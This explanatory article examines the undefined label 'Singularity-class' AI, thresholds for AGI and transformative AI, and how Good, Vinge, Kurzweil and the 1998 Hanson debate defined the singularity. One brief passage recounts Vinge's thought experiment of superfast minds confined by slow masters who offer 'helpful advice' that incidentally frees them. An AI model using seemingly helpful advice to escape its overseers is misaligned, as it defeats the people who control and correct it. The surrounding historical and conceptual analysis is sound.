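# "Singularity-class" AI and the problem of vague thresholds for transformative AI

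## What does it mean to call an AI "Singularity-class"?

"Singularity-class" AI, or "Singularity-grade" AI, is an informal label for artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring about a technological singularity, a supposed break in history caused by technology. Some writers describe the singularity as runaway acceleration, others as the arrival of superhuman minds or the point past which nobody can predict events. The label has no standard definition or agreed test. People often treat it and better-known terms for very capable AI, such as artificial general intelligence and transformative AI, as known points on a single scale.

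The label "Singularity-class" is awkward because a singularity is an event that happens to a civilisation, while the endings "-class" and "-grade" rate a single object, as when a navy groups its ships by class or a builder buys timber by grade. In AI, the ending works well enough when it refers to a known system. For example, The Innermost Loop's newsletter item *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 with "Fable-class intelligence", meaning that it performed about as well as Claude Fable, a more expensive Anthropic model. Anyone can test that claim by running both models on the same tasks. "Singularity-class" cannot be tested this way because there is no agreed example of a singularity-causing machine to use for comparison.

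Rating a system by an event assumes that some measurable property of the system brings the event about. Some definitions make this assumption explicit. *What is the Singularity?*, from the futurist publisher Transpolitica, describes a radical discontinuity in human history triggered by the emergence of comprehensively superhuman AIs. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, defines the event entirely by the AI's abilities: the singularity arrives once an AI has surpassed human intelligence and can improve itself better than people could. Under that definition, one could in principle determine whether the singularity had arrived by examining a system.

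Such a definition leaves out two of the three components of the singularity that the computer scientist Amnon Eden identified in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016). Superintelligence is a property of a mind, but the other two, acceleration and discontinuity, are properties of history. They also depend on things like how many copies of the mind its owner can afford to run, how fast factories make chips, and whether anyone lets it redesign its successor. If two companies had identical models, the one short of chips might cause neither acceleration nor discontinuity.

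### The label and its relatives

It is unclear who coined "Singularity-class". The closest similar term with a known author and date comes from Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction setting. Its entry *Singularity Levels*, which M. Alan Kazlev first published on 31 December 2001, grades minds by how many singularities they have passed. A mind at level SI:1 thinks thousands of times faster than an ordinary person. The scale runs to SI:6, and anything higher is hypothetical even within the story. Each level is incomprehensible to minds below it, so no mind can learn the exact rating of a mind above it. Lesser beings can observe a higher mind's physical size and some of what it does, but they have to take much of the rest on faith. Anyone certifying a real AI as "Singularity-class" would face a milder version of this problem, since the graders might well be less capable than the AI.

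The nearest defined term in technical writing is "seed AI". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses it for any AI that can program well enough to set off recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor until the process reaches superintelligence. Such a system would need skill at building AI, but at the start it might lag behind people at much else. It could therefore deserve the label "Singularity-class" for its consequences even if most of its users found it unremarkable.

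The established terms each describe something different:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes abilities. It is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, though authors differ on how wide the range must be and which people set the standard.
- Superintelligence describes a degree of superiority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's usual definition is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
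- Transformative AI describes effects. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker and writer on AI risk, applies it to AI with at least as large an impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

An AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, an AI that could do a scientist's whole job and nothing else might transform the world without being general. An AI that matched people at everything would be general, but it might not change much if it cost more to run than a person's salary. Superintelligence is by far the highest bar of the three, as AISafety.info points out, although it might follow soon after the others.

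Even established terms for advanced AI have no single meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms. It sorts the terms into four families, based on the form of the system (AGI, superintelligence), the technical route to it (such as seed AI or the emulation of a human brain), its effects on society (transformative AI), and particular critical capabilities. One such capability is starting an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. "Singularity-class" is not among the terms, and it would be hard to classify because "Singularity" fits the family based on effects on society, while "class" fits the one based on the form of the system.

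The review's appendix lists about twenty definitions of AGI, seven of superintelligence and six of transformative AI, and they differ in substance as well as phrasing. One definition of AGI requires human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, while another requires the ability to solve almost all the tasks that humans can. A third requires a picture of the world vastly more accurate than a human's, at least in the domains that matter for competing over resources. OpenAI's well-known definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is placed in a different family from the rest, so AGI appears in the taxonomy twice. Definitions of transformative AI vary even more. One requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. Another covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a threshold that the chatbots of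 2023 arguably met.

### Three ways of being "not well defined"

People who call these words ill defined may have any of three faults in mind, and each needs its own repair.

The word "singularity" is ambiguous because it has several distinct meanings. In July 2026, when several technology executives declared that the singularity had begun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of them had defined it. Journalists supplied their own definitions. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article for Fortune, explained it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Ten days later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) explained it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. An AI could meet either definition without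 meeting the other. It could speed up AI research while still failing at things most adults do easily, or it could surpass people at everything but be kept away from AI research by its owner. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, acknowledges the ambiguity in its first sentence and then divides usage into three schools, which it traces to I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil.

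Vagueness is a separate problem, in which a word has one meaning but that meaning leaves borderline cases unsettled. People who know what "tall" means still can't name the height at which a person becomes tall. Recursive self-improvement is vague in the same way. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, calls it a threshold that one can in principle check, because a system either is improving its own successor without human direction or isn't. Some of Shivam's own evidence suggests otherwise. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI that updates its own code completely autonomously. Many arrangements lie between the two. Engineers might approve every change the AI proposes, approve only the research plan, or glance at the results once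 a week. "Without human direction" fits the last arrangement better than the first, but its meaning doesn't specify where between them it starts to apply.

A term can also have a clear meaning and an exact cut-off but no way to measure it. "This lake holds more than ten thousand trout" is precise, but it remains a guess until someone works out how to count the fish. Sexton's phrase about an AI that can improve itself better than humans can also makes a meaningful comparison, but testing it would require giving the AI and a team of engineers the same improvement task, computing power and deadline, and deciding in advance how to score the results. For a long time, hardly anyone working on the singularity tried to provide a measurement. The idea was more than fifty years old when Lara, Lizcano and Martínez (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, presented their own metric as the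 first and remarked that earlier writers had offered only opinions on whether the singularity was possible or had arrived.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one fault does not fix the others. A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which sense they mean. Vagueness requires either a stipulated line, such as a voting age of eighteen, or tolerance for a grey area. If a measurement is missing, someone has to build a test and show that it measures the right thing. The policy researcher Helen Toner has written that the best AI systems are now inside the "fuzzy conceptual cloud" around AGI, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Much of that is ambiguity, because two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it is AGI, and more testing will not help them. If they settle on one definition, they still have to decide how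 close a match is close enough and how to measure it. *A Definition of AGI*, which uses the abilities of a "well-educated adult" as its standard, accordingly focuses largely on a scoring framework.

A loosely defined word can still be useful. Maas notes that governments have environmental policies without any agreement on what "the environment" includes. Vagueness becomes a problem when a predicted date or a legal duty depends on the word's meaning.

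### What a usable threshold has to state

A threshold is a stated value of a stated quantity at which a label, forecast or duty begins to apply. Anyone who proposes a threshold for very powerful AI has to specify five things.

1. The quantity. Training computation is one candidate and economic growth another. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested the time a human would need for a task, so that a "1-second AGI" can do most of what takes a person a second and a "1-month AGI" can do things like develop a new app.
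2. The cut-off. The review by Maas includes two definitions of a "frontier" model that both go by training computation. One suggests a line at 10^26 arithmetic operations and the other draws it at 2 × 10^24, a fiftyfold gap under the same name. Other definitions compare a model with the best existing ones, in which case the line moves with each major release.
3. Whose abilities or output count. The answer might be one model, a company or the world economy. The same review has an entry for a "tech company singularity", the transition after which a technology company could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort. A company might reach that point by running thousands of copies of a model that would never qualify alone.
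4. The test. A famous name is no guarantee of a definite one. The Turing test asks whether human judges take a machine for a person, and as AISafety.info observes, the ability it demands depends on how hard the judges probe. An AI far cleverer than its judges could even fail, since imitating a person exactly can be harder than outperforming one.
5. Whether people can recognise the crossing beforehand or only afterwards. A developer can add up the computation for a training run before starting it. Effects on society are another matter: Maas warns that people may be able to judge a system "transformative" only in retrospect, once it has had time to spread through the economy.

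"Singularity-class" settles none of the five. "Fable-class" is a loose term, but it nearly settles all five, because Fable's scores on public tests supply the quantity and the cut-off, and anyone with access to a rival model can run the same tests on it.

A threshold can meet all five requirements and still work poorly. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The rule specified a quantity and a number, applied to individual machines, and let exporters calculate the figure from a machine's design before shipping it. But chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. Operations per second were an easily measured proxy for what officials cared about, and within a few years ordinary machines exceeded the threshold. According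 to Maas, the controls became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries and may also have harmed American industry. Officials could at least see the proxy failing by watching the market, whereas anyone setting a threshold for singularity-causing AI has no earlier singularity to check it against.

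## What did early futurists mean by the Singularity?

Talk of a technological singularity goes back mainly to four people: the mathematician John von Neumann, the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Von Neumann's remark on the subject survives only second-hand. All four expected something enormous, but they differed on what would change, what would cause it, and how anyone could tell that it had arrived. Later writers often quote them together as though they had predicted the same event.

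### Von Neumann's remark

The oldest of the texts is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Together these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

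That one sentence is all there is. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and put no quotation marks around the remark, although he did put them around the sentence just before it, in which von Neumann worried that people might lose interest in science. Ulam also admitted in a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste (Ulam, 1957). The phrase "essential singularity" may therefore be Ulam's own.

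In this account, technology in general changes human affairs in general. Ulam does not mention a superhuman machine in the sentence, although elsewhere in the obituary he discussed the theory of automata that von Neumann had begun late in life. He also gave no threshold or quantity. The "appearance of approaching" something is how a trend looks to people living through it. In complex analysis, a function behaves so erratically near an essential singularity that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. If the two mathematicians meant the term technically, they were thinking more of a breakdown in regular behaviour than of a curve shooting upwards, but it may just have been a figure of speech.

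Later authors read their own theories into Ulam's sentence about von Neumann. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge took von Neumann to mean that technology would make the situation "unknowable". Ulam had reported only that human affairs could not go on as before, which is a different claim. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, credited von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. Ulam's phrase, "ever accelerating", is a much weaker claim. A car that gains one mile an hour every minute is always accelerating, but its speed doesn't grow exponentially. Kurzweil's quotation also omits the words about changes in human life, so only technology appears to approach the singularity.

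### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM. He argued that once engineers had a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. He expected that an "explosion" would clearly follow, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within the next century at all, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

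The version that everyone quotes came five years later. Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument from this definition has two steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to improve on their work and design something better than itself.
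2. The better machine could do the same again, and so could its successors. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Although Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, this inference depends only on machine design, as it had in his 1959 lecture. A seed AI that couldn't understand a joke would start the same loop. The definition therefore requires much more ability than is needed to start the intelligence explosion it is supposed to predict.

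The wider definition still has some merit, because designing a better mind may require most of what a mind can do. I. J. Good believed the machine would need great facility with ordinary language, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly. His claim that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make" also depends on the word "all" in his definition. If the machine excelled only at designing machines, people would still have to invent medicines and bridges until one of its successors could take over.

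The second step has a more serious gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could be small or slow. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some score of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good required, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion also requires that the gains neither shrink too fast nor take ever longer to achieve, and Good did not argue for this.

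The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. If so, human-level and ultraintelligent machines would be very close together, and it would hardly matter which served as the threshold. But Good called this only "fairly probable" and gave no evidence about how intelligence increases with spending.

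Good compared the machine with individual people, but companies design machines in large teams. An AI could outperform any individual engineer and still fall behind an industry that employs a hundred thousand of them, unless its owner could afford to run a great many copies.

Even so, this was the clearest threshold any of the four proposed. It specifies a quantity (intellectual performance) and a standard of comparison (the cleverest person at each activity). It lacks a test, because nobody has a complete list of intellectual activities and "far surpass" has no number. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He also expected the machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he treated that as a consequence, not as part of the definition.

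### Vinge's superhuman minds

Vinge's name for the Singularity refers to the part of the future that people cannot imagine. He taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and by his own account he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted in it that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

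Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist. He wrote that the prospect of the Singularity made it impossible to imagine an interstellar future realistically, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He still explained the word this way in 1995, when he told Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

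His fullest statement is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
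- The connection between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the awake computer is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He suggested that the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. On his account, the Singularity could therefore happen without any machine that anyone would call "Singularity-class".

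Amplification also makes the threshold much harder to place, because people whose tools gradually improve have no equivalent of the moment when, in Vinge's story, a computer wakes up. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He plainly didn't believe the Singularity had happened by 1993, so top marks can't have been his criterion, but he offered no other.

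Vinge distinguished two degrees of superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. To show what speed alone could do, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed. To illustrate this, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast, and he doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

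Weak superhumanity is almost measurable, because if a mind is equal to a person's, one need only compare their speeds. But Vinge considered strong superhumanity more important. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

Vinge based his date mostly on computer hardware, since the awake computer, the network and the intimate interface all depend on it and its power had grown along a remarkably steady curve. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar years to avoid a "relative-time ambiguity". He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that had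 not ended by December 2026. He still left it ambiguous what would count as the event.

Vinge acknowledged that little was known about the hardware required. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most thought that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this group was right, the Singularity might never come.

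Vinge described several changes that people should see as the Singularity approached. He expected automation to replace workers in higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 that seemed to take more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought other creative people would come to share science-fiction writers' trouble in imagining the future. Vinge did not say how large any of these changes had to be, so they might show that the Singularity was getting nearer, but no level of unemployment or speed at which ideas spread would show that it had arrived.

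Vinge's description of failure is closer to a real test because it gives observable events and a rough date. He wrote that if nobody could automate the complicated work of designing hardware, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never woke up. Success would come without such notice, because he thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

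The 1993 essay also uses the word "Singularity" in several senses. Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", in contrast to von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress. Later he described a future without "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Elsewhere he called it "a point where our models must be discarded", which defines it in terms of human predictions. A charitable reading treats these as a single chain of events, in which superhuman minds cause runaway progress, which makes the future unpredictable. That works as long as the three arrive together. But a superhuman mind might cost so much to run that it changed little, or it might hit the diminishing returns that Good overlooked. Then there would be superhumanity with no runaway, and readers of the essay could reasonably disagree about whether the Singularity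 had occurred.

Vinge didn't always treat the world after the Singularity as unknowable either. He went on to describe it in some detail, as a world with very fast communication between minds, where pieces of the self could be copied and merged.

Other writers soon described the Singularity without superhuman minds, which Vinge considered its cause. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Stiegler in the magazine Analog, in which a character credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people.

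### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil likewise based his definition on the speed of change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his 2005 book, he defined it as a "future period" in which fast and deep change would irreversibly transform human life. Unlike an event, which has a date at least in principle, a period can begin so gradually that people living in it disagree about whether it has started. He also described the Singularity in the book as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, an idea he repeated in *Reinventing humanity*, an article for The Futurist. In both the 2001 essay and the book, he wrote that the Singularity has many "faces".

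Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain why the Singularity must come. He argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because the best methods from one stage help to create the next, as when engineers use better computers to design still better ones. Successful technologies also attract more investment, which increases the growth rate itself. Each technique eventually reaches its limits, as he expected transistor shrinking to do by 2019, but a new one then takes over. He counted five such techniques in computing, starting with the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 American census, and considered biological evolution an earlier part of the same acceleration.

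From this, Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives that total, whereas smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000. A bigger worry is that he measured overall progress by the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes of fundamental approach, and someone has to decide which changes are fundamental enough to count.

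Kurzweil's account includes superhuman minds. Just before defining the Singularity in the 2001 essay, he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who use their time to become more intelligent still. This is close to Good's loop, except that the scientists improve themselves. But Kurzweil saw them as a stage on a curve that began with the first living cells, and he said that growth would stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity. The change would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their minds, but someone who had merged with the technology might keep up and notice no rupture. He also rejected Vinge's central idea, arguing that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

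The dates come from a comparison between computers and brains. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, his round figure for the human race, would perform 2 × 10^26. He projected that $1,000 of computing would match one brain around 2023 and the whole human race around 2049. He acknowledged that his brain estimate might be wrong by orders of magnitude but said that this would shift the dates only a little. By his growth formula, a tenfold error moves the 2023 date by about three years.

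These figures measure the price of computation, not what a machine can do with it. The exact-looking dates therefore apply to hardware, the part of the problem that was easiest to extrapolate. Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He hoped to get the software mainly by copying the design of the brain, and he expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside.

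Ray Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, refer to different predictions. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 claim sets a demanding standard of ability. An AI could surpass the average adult at every task and still not meet it, because it fails at something only a few specialists can do.

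The 2045 date, by contrast, comes from adding up computing power. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil assumed that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains together, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that price, one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race. He calculated that machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but did not count that as the Singularity because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He chose the billionfold threshold because it seemed large enough to him, not because of any feature of the curve, and a different multiple would have given a different year. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

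### The four accounts side by side

| Author | What changes | Cause | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Human affairs as people know them | Accelerating technology and changes in the way people live | None | None |
| Good | Machines take over invention from people | A machine that can design better machines | Far surpassing any person at all intellectual activities | Probably before the end of the twentieth century |
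| Vinge | The human era ends and old models fail | Superhuman intelligence, by any of four routes | The first superhuman mind, or the runaway that follows it | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Human life and thought, through merger with machines | Exponential growth of technology | One year's new computing power reaches a billion times that of all human brains | 2045 |

Suppose a company built an AI that designed better AI than any team of engineers could, but was mediocre at everything else. The intelligence explosion could begin at once by the standard of Good's 1959 lecture, although the machine would not be ultraintelligent under his 1964 definition. Readers of Vinge would have to decide whether superhuman skill in one field makes a superhuman mind, and might prefer to wait and see whether runaway progress followed. The machine would not affect Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 until it changed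 how much computing power people could buy. Anyone following von Neumann would have to watch what happened to human affairs.

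## Why did critics say the Singularity was not well defined?

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to argue about one version of the Singularity at a time. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he wrote that conversations on the subject wandered too much for any single idea to get much scrutiny. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept alone. Thirteen did, but I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who were also invited, did not. Vinge answered all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the argument on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists.

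### Bostrom's three components

Nick Bostrom was one of the thirteen. He observed that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that the same author sometimes did too. He counted at least three:

- Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

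Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third didn't, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another. The answer also affects whether Vinge's forecast for 2005 to 2030 would count as failed or as correct with a mistake in the details.

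Bostrom wanted to keep unpredictability out of the definition of the singularity because he thought it created a "mental block". Calling the world after the singularity unpredictable means that nobody can know anything about it, which is a much stronger claim than that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

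Bostrom also disagreed with the claim that no prediction is possible. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing superintelligences, he thought some of their behaviour should be predictable using economics. He also suggested listing the values that influential people would probably hold when the first superintelligence appeared, and working out what the world would look like if a superintelligence pursued each of them to the limit. This last method works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom admitted that they might accidentally fail to do so, but he treated that as a serious mistake, not the normal case. His objection does not depend on this method, because a single reliable prediction is enough to refute the claim.

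Other participants found "unpredictable" vague as well as too strong. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that predicting something usually means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, as people could before the 1996 American presidential election, and rarely means being certain. By that standard, a future is completely unpredictable only if every possibility is equally likely, and physics already makes some things, such as signals faster than light, very improbable. On the list, Hal Finney took up the popular comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that a butterfly has no idea what people are thinking but avoids large animals, which is a fair model of people given how often they try to catch butterflies. If prediction comes in degrees, a definition of the Singularity based on unpredictability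 has to state how much of their foresight people must lose.

### What Vinge gave up

In his reply, Vinge reduced his concept to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the "mild form" of his claim and still thought it very credible. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong form, in which superhuman minds are unknowable, but he found a less extreme possibility increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but draw on extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a mind because much of their own thinking is also unconscious.

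He also described verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. That left superintelligence at the centre of the concept and made unpredictability a matter of degree. This view retreated considerably from the 1993 essay, which had called intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity.

Vinge agreed that the name itself was misleading. Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, thought its mathematical connotations encouraged apocalyptic thinking and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge replied that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. Seven years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he again explained what he meant, comparing the event to a place in mathematics where some regularity is lost.

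Given the milder wording, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and wrote that the main dispute was now about timing. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that over a billion years, superhuman AI might appear and make the world very hard for us to envision. Vinge expected the same change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, reasoning that minds that can run simulations faster should make progress faster. Hanson answered that computers had become much faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Before that, progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years even though brains had not become any faster. Finney thought computers might still be contributing too little to show an effect.

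Hanson's objection may work against a forecast of rapid change, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's two points, because neither is about speed. Neither point provides a test. "Less understandable" has no cut-off and doesn't specify whose understanding counts. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, remarked during the discussion that people already said no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747.

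### A concept or an event?

By 11 September, Hanson was frustrated. He complained that plenty of people expected a large and rapid change, yet "few seem to agree on what that is or why they think that". Discussions turned into lists of possibilities before anyone had properly criticised one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), a programmer who hoped to build a seed AI himself, replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract for anyone to check. He argued that a useful debate needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge, and he listed some of the factual questions it would have to answer, such as how long computing would keep improving and how a seed AI would develop. Hanson retorted that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend the concept with a coherent analysis, Hanson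 was content for everyone to agree that Vinge had not defended it.

Yudkowsky then said that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. Yudkowsky saw it as a real event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. If it came about through brain enhancement, Yudkowsky's detailed account of seed AI would be irrelevant.

People could talk sensibly about gold for thousands of years before chemists could define it, because they had lumps of it to compare. Nobody has a sample singularity, so anyone who wants to know whether two writers mean the same event has to compare their descriptions. Yudkowsky did this when he argued that his version was recognisably an instance of Vinge's because it included unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules. He was defining the Singularity by its features, and Hanson wanted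 people to examine that definition.

Vinge sent the list his own summary on 16 September. He listed three possibilities: a hard takeoff, which is very fast; a soft takeoff, which is gradual; and a "null" case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". The null case covers two very different outcomes. Superhuman intelligence might never arrive, or it might arrive without people noticing, perhaps because it is spread through a network or an economy. If nobody has seen a singularity by 2030, Vinge's sceptics could therefore say that it didn't happen, while his supporters could say that it happened unnoticed.

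Observers disagreed about whether the Singularity had already happened or ever would. One of Vinge's scenarios was "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines together form a kind of superhuman organism. Vinge said that when he spoke at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience thought this version had happened centuries ago. Sullivan argued similarly on the list that writing, money and contract law already let firms do things too complicated for any one mind to grasp, so as far as superhuman accomplishments were concerned, "the Singularity happened already". Mike Lorrey, another contributor, argued that it would never happen. He thought of the singularity as the limit of what a person can foresee, and since people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead, the limit would always move away from them.

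Vinge conceded to Lorrey that someone who became superhuman would see the change as a moving horizon. But he expected a change as great as that between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted that the same person would still exist to look back on it. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, though that description misses most of what has happened.

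Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of the concept. This verdict is harsh but close to the truth, since Vinge himself had written that his two points left the form of the world afterwards completely open. Yudkowsky summed up the fortnight's discussion in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the mathematician, the nanotechnologist and the economist each see the Singularity in terms of their own profession.

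### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later, Yudkowsky was complaining about much the same thing as Hanson. In a blog post, Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
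- Event Horizon, the school of Vinge. The core claim is that minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that one would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds improved by technology can improve the technology, which closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and quickly produces superintelligence.

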